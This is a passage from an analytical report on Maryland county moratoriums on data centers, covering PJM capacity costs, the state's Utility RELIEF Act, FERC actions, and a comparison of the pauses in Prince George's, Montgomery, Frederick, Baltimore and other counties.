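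Stopping the Landover campus would almost certainly have left the July price at the cap, because PJM was short by more than eight times the campus's 820 megawatts. Those 820 megawatts equal about half a percent of the peak demand PJM forecast for 2028/29, and the forecast may not have included the campus. An earlier PJM forecast had Pepco's peak demand growing by only 5 megawatts between 2024 and 2030, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel.

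A pause reduces regional demand only if the data center doesn't open somewhere else on the grid. If Lerner's future tenant chose Loudoun County instead, Prince George's residents would pay nearly the same capacity charge. Many counties acting together could have more effect, but they would have to eliminate most of PJM's shortage before prices fell much.

The pause gives residents more protection from local costs because Pepco has less reason to build substations for large projects that can't get county approval. That supports Lapp's argument for delaying projects until the state's rules are ready.

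A pause could also reduce Maryland's share of the "backstop," a special purchase of capacity that PJM has planned to help fill its shortage. Under PJM's plan, customers could pay for the backstop over 15 years. It could cost Maryland customers as much as $562 million, according to *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power* (Azhar, 2026). The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) wrote in comments to the Public Service Commission that the state's share would depend on its utilities' own forecasts of data center growth. If Pepco removed paused projects from its forecasts, that share should fall. But the county's moratorium does not stop developers from requesting power, so Pepco could keep counting paused projects.

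### The argument about fixed costs

The industry replies that large customers can lower everyone else's rates. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, because it has to maintain its lines and substations however much electricity people use. If a new customer increases a utility's sales by 10 percent, pays the same rate as everyone else, and can be served without new equipment, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls by about 9 percent.

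Evidence from other parts of the country supports this. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consulting firm's review of the research, describes large rate increases in places where electricity use fell. It also cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study with similar findings, except in PJM's region. A Georgia Tech working paper found a small average increase in rates after the first data center arrived in a county.

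The exception for PJM matters most here. New customers spread costs when the grid has room for them, but PJM is short of capacity and is building expensive lines. A data center in Prince George's County might still help pay for Pepco's existing local network. At present, households would pay less overall only if that saving exceeded the campus's share of new capacity and transmission costs, and nobody has shown that it would.

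Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from these costs. Bowring told Utility Dive that they could not keep that promise under PJM's current rules. A company can pay for its own substation, but its demand still raises the auction price for everyone. He wants data centers to arrange their own power supply or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. That would solve most of the capacity problem, although data centers could still raise energy and transmission costs.

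### The state's rules

Maryland's main new law on the subject is the Utility RELIEF Act, which Governor Wes Moore signed on May 12, 2026. It strengthens the state's large-load tariff, a set of rates and conditions for customers that use a lot of electricity.

The previous law covered customers of at least 100 megawatts that used, on average, at least 80 percent of their maximum. The new thresholds are 25 megawatts and 60 percent, according to *Every Single Thing in Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act of 2026*, a summary by the environmental group CCAN Action Fund. The lower usage threshold could matter as much as the lower size threshold. A Landover campus that averaged 70 percent of its maximum would have been large enough for the old tariff, but the 80 percent threshold would apparently have excluded it.

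The law also requires the Public Service Commission to determine whether a data center has directly or indirectly caused transmission or capacity costs and, if so, to charge it for them. Utilities must pass on to data centers any capacity costs that PJM assigns to them. These rules provide strong protection against costs from a future campus in Landover, but Maryland can't use them to charge a data center in Virginia.

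The Commission still has to turn the law into detailed rules. In July it asked for comments on large-load tariffs and PJM's backstop, but it does not appear to have finished by early December. In the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Immediate action needed to protect customers from data center-driven costs*, Lapp urged the Commission to act before PJM made its purchase, arguing that later rules could not protect households if the expected data centers never came to Maryland. This is a convincing reason to hurry, because the Commission cannot charge companies that never open.

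The county's task force also wanted a state surcharge on data centers' energy use. A surcharge would lower household bills only if the state gave the money back to customers. It would also match capacity costs poorly, because those depend mainly on demand at the busiest hours, and a charge on total use would be the same for a kilowatt-hour at 3 a.m. as for one during a heat wave. The new tariff is a better way to recover costs that the Commission can trace to a particular data center, though the surcharge might still help pay for the rest.

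The Public Service Commission must also set up the state registry due in January 2027, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Utility RELIEF (Reducing Energy Load Inflation for Everyday Families) Act* (2026), an official summary of the bill. The registry could reveal duplicate requests for power within Maryland, but not in Virginia or Pennsylvania unless those states share their records. It will start too late for PJM's December auction.

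By early December, the state did not appear to have published its study of data centers' impact, which was due on September 1. The Prince George's council therefore can't yet use the findings to write its own rules.

On September 23, Moore proposed regulations for data centers but did not call for a pause or ban (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*). His decision leaves pauses to the counties, so a developer that can't build in one county can still try another. Any part of the plan that needs a new law must wait until the legislature next meets, in January 2027.

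### The federal rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees PJM and has the most power over the costs residents already pay. Lapp's office filed a complaint with FERC in May 2026 about Maryland's $2 billion share of transmission costs. Maryland lawmakers backed the complaint, as Howland (2026) reported in *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*.

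On June 18, FERC ordered PJM and five other grid operators to defend or revise their rules for large customers, according to Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*. FERC asked for clearer transmission costs and less cost-shifting. The order does not by itself refund anything or change how PJM divides the $22 billion. Lapp's office and consumer advocates in three other states have asked FERC to expand and clarify the order.

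PJM sent FERC its backstop plan on July 31. In the filing, PJM acknowledged that success would depend on states protecting their retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). That makes the unfinished work at Maryland's Public Service Commission more urgent. PJM had hoped to make the purchase in September, but it is unclear whether FERC has approved the plan.

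The next decision is whether to delay the December 9 auction, which will set capacity prices for the year beginning in June 2029. In November, consumer advocates and Monitoring Analytics asked PJM to postpone it until PJM had taken data centers out of the forecast, warning of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026). Maryland and four other states then took the request to FERC (Focal News, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*, 2026). PJM replied that the price cap already protects customers and that a delay would be disruptive. The cap limits the increase, but it still allows a price about 11 times what PJM paid for 2024/25.

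## The pauses in Montgomery, Frederick and Baltimore Counties

By the summer of 2026, a company that couldn't build a data center in Prince George's County had fewer other places to try in Maryland. As of August 10, 13 counties had temporary moratoriums and Harford County had banned data centers altogether, according to Nachman's *Counties scramble to respond to data centers, setting moratoriums, a ban* (2026). Zenith Research found that 75 percent of the Marylanders it surveyed were concerned about data centers, including more than 60 percent each of Democrats, Republicans and independents, according to WCBM's *Maryland data center debate intensifies as local rules diverge* (2026). The concern extends beyond Landover, though it doesn't necessarily mean people want a ban.

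### Montgomery County

Atmosphere Data Centers, a California company, wants to build a campus at a closed power plant in Dickerson, in rural western Montgomery County. The campus would use up to 69,300 gallons of water a day, according to MoCo Monitor's *Council Hearing Set on Two-Year Data Center Permit Moratorium* (2026), a summary of a council member's announcement. That is about a seventieth of the 5 million gallons that opponents of the Landover campus cite for a hyperscale data center.

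Atmosphere told the council in July 2026 that it would spend more than $70 million on a substation, at no cost to taxpayers or other electricity customers, The Banner reported. The promise covers local equipment but not regional capacity or transmission costs.

Montgomery County already had at least four data centers, but its zoning code did not define them. The code classed them as cable communications systems, which companies can build anywhere in the county, according to MoCo Monitor's *Elrich Signs Six-Month Data Center Development Moratorium* (2026). A company could therefore build a hyperscale campus under a rule written for cable systems.

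Council president Natali Fani-González and two colleagues had been trying since January to regulate data centers through a zoning amendment, ZTA 26-01. It would have limited data centers to industrial zones and required the county to review each one individually. It would also have required developers to use clean energy for all their power, larger setbacks, and cooling systems that do not use drinking water, according to MoCo Monitor's *County Executive Orders 6-Month Data Center Development Moratorium* (2026).

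On June 12, before the council finished its work, County Executive Marc Elrich ordered the permitting department to stop accepting and processing applications for new data centers for six months. The order covered Dickerson and could end early if the council adopted permanent zoning rules, according to MoCo Monitor's *Elrich Signs Executive Order Pausing Data Center Permits* (2026).

The primary election was 11 days away. Term limits barred Elrich from running for executive again, and he was running for the council while council members Will Jawando, Evan Glass and Andrew Friedson ran to replace him, MyMCMedia reported. Jawando and Glass had each introduced a moratorium bill in May. The candidates may well have believed in a pause, but they also had little reason to oppose one.

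Glass's bill, Expedited Bill 19-26, proposed a six-month pause. Jawando's bill, Expedited Bill 24-26, co-sponsored by council member Kristin Mink, would have stopped building permits for two years. The Montgomery County Civic Federation (2026), which represents neighborhood groups, supported Jawando's bill. It argued that the county could not write a complete set of rules in six months, and that some issues were up to state or federal regulators.

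The federation was right that six months was too short, since the council had already worked on ZTA 26-01 for almost that long without passing it. The point about other regulators is a weaker argument for any particular length, because the county cannot control when they finish. The council's Economic Development Committee settled on 18 months as a compromise.

Atmosphere had appealed Elrich's order, arguing that he had exceeded his authority. On July 28 the council voted 11–0 to pass an amended Bill 19-26, which replaced the order. The moratorium covers projects that do not yet have building permits, according to S&P Global (2026), so it includes Dickerson. It does not affect existing data centers and runs until early 2028, according to MyMCMedia's *Montgomery County pauses new data centers for 18 months*.

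A developer can still ask a court to strike down the law, despite Fani-González's claim to The Banner that "they can't appeal it." But Atmosphere would have a harder case than it had against the executive order, because the council had held public hearings and used its full legislative process. Prince George's County passed its moratorium as a resolution, which leaves it open to a procedural challenge that Montgomery avoided.

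Montgomery's law also sets a clearer size limit. It covers a building or group of buildings with an actual or projected combined monthly demand of at least 25 megawatts. A developer can't avoid the limit by splitting a 100-megawatt campus into five 20-megawatt buildings, or by opening with only a few servers running. "Monthly demand" presumably means the highest rate of use during a month, a common utility measure for large customers. The 25-megawatt threshold matches the one in the state's new rules for large electricity users.

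A single 20-megawatt data center falls below the definition's size limit, so the moratorium apparently doesn't apply to it. The council may have intended this, since its main concern was hyperscale projects, but 20 megawatts is as much power as about 16,000 homes use on average.

On the same day, the council unanimously passed a much-changed version of ZTA 26-01. *Data Center Legislation* (Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles, 2026), a memo from the amendment's sponsors to their colleagues, had proposed defining hyperscale data centers and prohibiting them in every zone. The memo called this a "bridge" to permanent rules. The Banner reported that companies will not be able to build data centers until planners and the council decide where to allow them.

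Montgomery's prohibition may matter more than its moratorium. If the county council cannot agree on permanent rules by early 2028, the moratorium will end, but the zoning will apparently still forbid hyperscale data centers, which would favor opponents. If the Prince George's council fails to agree by July 2028, its old rules will again allow them by right in many zones, which would favor developers.

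### Frederick County

Frederick County had a large campus under construction before it adopted its 2026 pause. In 2021 developers bought 2,100 acres in the south of the county for a project called Quantum Frederick. The site near Adamstown includes the former Eastalco aluminum smelter, idle since 2010, according to Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026). Smelters use enormous amounts of electricity, so the land already had much of the infrastructure that data centers need.

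Frederick County Executive Jessica Fitzwater first paused data centers in June 2023, while a work group studied how to regulate them. In May 2025, she and the council agreed to confine data centers to the Eastalco area. They wanted to prevent sprawl and save other industrial land for businesses such as life sciences companies, according to the Maryland Department of Planning. Fitzwater ordered another pause that June because council members and residents feared that developers would rush in applications before the new limits took effect, according to Frederick County (2025).

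In September 2025, the council passed Bill 25-09, which limited data centers to industrial land inside a new overlay zone. An ordinance in January 2026 then set the zone's boundaries. The zone covered 2,614 acres, and the council rezoned 838 acres of farmland for data centers, according to WFRE's *Frederick County Approves Petition for Data Center Referendum*.

Some news reports describe the zone as a limit on data centers and others as an expansion, and both descriptions are fair. Nachman reported that developers could previously have used about 5,000 acres of industrial land across the county, so the zone, which covers less than 1 percent of the county, cut the available area roughly in half. But it was about 1,000 acres larger than the planning commission had recommended, and it included farmland the county had previously protected.

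#### The referendum

The extra acreage led opponents to seek a referendum on the January ordinance. They submitted 24,053 signatures, of which election officials accepted 21,029, according to the Circuit Court for Frederick County's *Opinion and Order* (2026). They needed 15,611, or 7 percent of the county's registered voters. This petition is better evidence of local opposition than the Landover one, because officials checked that the signers were registered to vote in the county.

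Four voters and seven companies, including data center developers, sued to keep the question off the ballot. Frederick's charter lets voters challenge a "law" that the council enacts under the charter. The four exceptions include taxes but not zoning. The plaintiffs argued that the ordinance was not a law enacted under the charter, because the council had passed it under the state's land-use procedures.

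The judge found the charter ambiguous and turned to a recording of the board that drafted it in 2011. Members had discussed listing zoning as an exception but decided against it, because they thought people could already appeal zoning decisions and worried that a new exception would make the public think the land-use rules were changing. The judge concluded that they had never meant to allow zoning referendums. The recording supports that conclusion, but a voter who read only the charter's list of exceptions could easily have thought otherwise.

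The court also found that the petition lacked the ordinance's full and accurate text, so it would have failed even if voters could challenge zoning. The Supreme Court of Maryland heard the case on June 30, the day before the deadline for ballot questions, and upheld the decision within hours. It said in a short order, *In the Matter of Frederick County Data Center Referendum Committee* (2026), that it would give its reasons later.

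A successful referendum might have left no land for new data centers, rather than just a smaller zone, unless the council drew another map. Bill 25-09 would still have required every new data center to be inside the overlay, but voters would have thrown out the ordinance that mapped it.

#### The 2026 pause and the rejected deal

Fitzwater signed a new executive order the day after the court's ruling. She told the county's Planning and Permitting Division to stop accepting, reviewing or considering applications for data centers and the substations that serve them until December 31, 2026, MeriTalk SLG reported. She said the number of signatures showed that many residents had real concerns, and that she wanted to see the state's study of data centers before going further.

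Fitzwater's order covered planning and permits because one county division handles both, whereas County Executive Aisha Braveboy's orders in Prince George's could cover only permits.

But Fitzwater's exemptions are broad, so the pause mainly affects newer projects. Her order does not affect projects that were already under construction or had development approvals before June 17, 2025, the day the council took up Bill 25-09. It also exempts land for which the county had by then approved a letter on the roads, schools and other public facilities a project would need. By late August the county had accepted data center applications on nearly 1,300 acres, according to WCBM, an area about half the size of the overlay zone.

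Fitzwater told Nachman that the county had no way "to take away approvals that were already given". That is largely true of buildings well under construction, whose owners probably have vested rights, but less true of projects where construction hasn't started, because developers' rights vest late in Maryland. Frederick County chose to protect approved projects more than the state's vested rights rule requires.

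The county then tried to negotiate with the developer. On September 1 Fitzwater announced an agreement with Catellus, the main developer of the Eastalco site, now called the Frederick Digital Campus. Catellus would pay for more than $110 million of community projects, including:

- $30 million for renovations at an elementary school
- $40 million for a community center and recreation
- $14.5 million for job training and technical education
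- $10.5 million for preserving farmland

Catellus also offered to cut the campus by about 3.3 million square feet, or nearly 20 percent. That implies an original plan of roughly 17 million square feet, about four times the size of the Landover campus. Catellus's campus would also have used 80 percent less drinking water once a system for reusing wastewater was ready.

Conduit Street reported that Catellus expected the finished campus to bring in about $215 million a year in county taxes and fees. Sage Policy Group's 2023 forecast for a Frederick campus was $41 million. The two forecasts may not cover the same buildings or taxes, but a difference that large is a good reason for the county to ask for the calculations.

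Fitzwater called the agreement "good, responsive government", but rejected it 13 days later after hearing from residents. *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer* (Gibson, 2026) reported that she also extended the pause to July 1, 2027. The rejection pleased opponents, but Catellus already had approval for much of the campus, and without the agreement it has no known obligation to make the campus smaller or pay for the school.

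Prince George's County could face the same problem if it follows its task force's advice to negotiate community benefits agreements. A developer has more reason to offer concessions before its project is approved, and residents may see a later offer as an attempt to buy their consent.

Council member Brad Young did not want Frederick's 2026 pause. He said the county had already consulted the public and agreed on rules, and he preferred to keep data centers in one area, regulate them strictly and tax them heavily. Young had a stronger case than the people who made the same argument in Prince George's, because Frederick had finished a new zoning law.

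### Baltimore County

Baltimore County's dispute began with a project much like the one planned at Landover Mall. Security Land & Development Co. wanted to turn a vacant Social Security Administration building in Woodlawn into a 150-megawatt data center on 42 acres. Woodlawn is in a mostly minority area, and some residents objected that it already had more than its share of environmental problems, The Banner reported.

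The Baltimore County Council made data centers easier to build in 2024, when it passed a law allowing them in parts of the county. Izzy Patoka was the only member to vote against it. "Council members are often expected to be subject matter experts, and we're not," he later told The Banner. In January 2026, Patoka and David Marks introduced a bill to repeal the law. Repeal would have left the zoning code with no rule on where data centers could go.

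All seven council members sponsored Bill 3-26, which the council passed unanimously on February 2, 2026. The bill barred the county from issuing data center permits until the Planning Board had studied the centers' economic and environmental effects and recommended rules. The board also had to hold a public hearing. Security Land had not applied for permits, so the bill stopped its Woodlawn project at an early stage. But the company's lawyer said the company was close to an agreement with a data center operator.

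Developers, unions and the Maryland Tech Council asked for a shorter pause. Patoka proposed an amendment to end it on August 30, but his colleagues rejected the change 5–2. This was consistent with his earlier vote, since he wanted the county to study data centers before allowing them but not to take a year doing it.

#### How long the first pause was

Reports differ on the length of this pause. CCAN Action Fund's *Maryland Counties Are Pressing "Pause" on Data Centers* lists it as one year, while The BayNet reported that it would last "through as late as the end of 2026". The lengths differ because the bill, according to The Banner, would end the pause 90 days after the council received the study, and no later than January 1, 2027.

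The bill therefore set a maximum length for the pause, which was 11 months from the vote on February 2, or almost 12 from January 5, when the council introduced the bill. Counting from January 5 is also reasonable because the bill applied retroactively to that date, according to mjbommar.

The 90-day rule would have shortened the pause significantly only if the Planning Board had finished its study early. The study was due on October 1, and 90 days after that is December 30, close to when the pause would have ended anyway.

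#### The study and the extension

Baltimore County staff presented a draft study to the Planning Board on July 16. They recommended putting data centers mainly in industrial areas and prohibiting them on farmland and outside the Urban-Rural Demarcation Line, the boundary the county uses to limit suburban growth, according to The Banner. They also wanted to keep data centers away from schools, homes, parks and day care centers, according to WMAR's *Report on data centers in Baltimore County recommends strict regulations*.

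These recommendations are firmer than those of the Prince George's task force. One resident at the meeting was encouraged by the proposed protections because developers often chose communities that were already overburdened. But steering data centers to industrial land may not protect those communities.

Marks first said he would propose six more months, but he and other members later asked for a year. The proposal was to continue the pause through the end of 2027, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County to vote on extending data center moratorium until December 2027*. Marks told WMAR that the public needed much more opportunity to comment on land use, taxes and water. The council passed the one-year extension on September 22 (Bansil, 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*).

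Marks had a fair reason to want more time, but the extension is hard to justify as time for study. The county had a detailed draft by July. A year is generous for public comment and for turning the recommendations into a zoning law, and council members could have started both before the first pause ended.

### Anne Arundel and Worcester Counties

Anne Arundel County's council unanimously passed a 15-month moratorium on September 21, 2026, choosing it over a ban (Gellman, 2026, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*). The moratorium lets existing data centers expand, including one of about 109,000 square feet in Severn. In July, Worcester County adopted its 12-month pause on data centers and cable landing stations, where undersea communications cables come ashore. That pause also covers applications already filed, and the county has put related zoning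 appeals on hold.

### The pauses compared

The table shows the rules as of early December 2026, including extensions. The Prince George's row is based on Nature Forward's account of the adopted resolution.

| County | Legal instrument | What it stops | Size threshold | Latest end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prince George's | Council resolution | Subdivision plans and detailed site plans, but apparently not permits | "Hyperscale", with no number | July 7, 2028 |
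| Montgomery | Council law, plus a zoning amendment | Projects without building permits | 25 MW | Early 2028 for the moratorium; the zoning prohibition appears to have no end date |
| Frederick | Executive order | New applications for data centers and their substations; many earlier projects are exempt | None reported | July 1, 2027 |
| Baltimore County | Council law | Permits | None reported | End of 2027 |
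| Anne Arundel | Council moratorium | New data centers, but not expansions of existing ones | None reported | About December 2027 |
| Worcester | Commissioners' resolution | Permits and zoning appeals, including pending cases | None reported | July 2027 |

The Landover campus needed only permits in July 2026. A moratorium like Montgomery's or Baltimore County's would have stopped it directly, but an order like Frederick's would probably have exempted it because the campus's approvals dated from 2024.

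### Was the Prince George's pause the longest?

Prince George's County's pause was the longest in Maryland when its council voted on July 7, 2026. The next longest on CCAN Action Fund's list from later that month is Howard County's 17-month pause, which the county passed on June 1 to run through November 2, 2027 (Howard County, 2026). Most of the others on the list were for six months or a year.

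Prince George's County's two-year moratorium still appears to be the longest that any Maryland county had passed by early December. Montgomery's and Anne Arundel's came later and run for 18 and 15 months, respectively. The Prince George's moratorium also ends last, about five months after Montgomery's.

Prince George's County's lead is much smaller if extensions count. Baltimore County's pause, measured from its retroactive start on January 5, 2026, to the end of 2027, is less than a week short of two years. Prince George's stays ahead because its earlier pauses go back to September 2025, although they had gaps. The order could change, because the Prince George's moratorium ends early if the council passes comprehensive rules.

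A longer pause is not necessarily stricter. Harford County banned data centers in June, so an Inside Climate News article republished by Spotlight PA (2026) was wrong to say that the July vote made Prince George's the most restrictive jurisdiction in Maryland for them. Montgomery's rules have arguably been stricter too since July 28, at least for projects of 25 megawatts or more, because they stop building permits and the zoning prohibition can outlast the moratorium.

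Harford County Executive Bob Cassilly argued for a ban, saying the county had already studied the question and did not have enough electricity for hyperscale data centers, so it had no reason to pause and study it again. This is a good argument while the shortage lasts, but if a utility or developer later supplied the power, the county would need another reason to keep the ban.

Taylor Frazier McCollum, who started the Landover petition, told Nachman that moratoriums just give counties a chance to let data centers in later. Some officials would agree but see nothing wrong with that. Elrich said he believed it was "possible to do them right", and Montgomery council members said they did not want to shut down existing data centers.

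### The national count

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, identified 54 local data center moratoriums across the United States in a report released on July 29, 2026, according to S&P Global. Nachman's count of 13 Maryland counties less than two weeks later would equal almost a quarter of that total. The two counts may use different rules, so this is not a reliable measure of Maryland's share, but the state clearly has far more moratoriums than its size would suggest.

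Part of the reason is that Maryland's counties have more legal power to adopt pauses than Virginia's do. Even so, supervisors in Loudoun County, Virginia, voted 6–1 in July to have their staff study a pause, Venable reported.

Statewide pauses are much rarer. The Bipartisan Policy Center found that at least 15 states had considered one, and New York's governor ordered the first on hyperscale data centers in July 2026. In Maryland, a bill for a temporary statewide ban stalled in a House committee in February, and Governor Wes Moore later declined to call for a pause.

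Counts of local moratoriums differ widely because there is no standard definition. Some lists cover only counties, while others include cities and towns. Caroline County's one-year pause applies only outside its towns (Ceryanek, 2026, *Caroline County commissioners approve a one-year moratorium on new data centers*). If a town there passed its own pause, a national list could count one moratorium or two.

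Extensions also make the pauses harder to count. By July 2026, Prince George's County's executive and council had together adopted six separate pauses or extensions. A list of places would count the county once, while a list of government actions could count it six times. Leaving out expired measures would give another total.

Lists also differ on whether to include bans, proposals and pauses that apply only to large data centers. Harford's ban is not a moratorium, and Loudoun's vote only started a study, but both could appear on a list of local restrictions. Counts also depend on their date, because so many governments acted at around the same time. In mid-July, CCAN Action Fund listed nine Maryland counties with a pause or ban. By August 10, adding Harford's ban to Nachman's count brought the total to 14.
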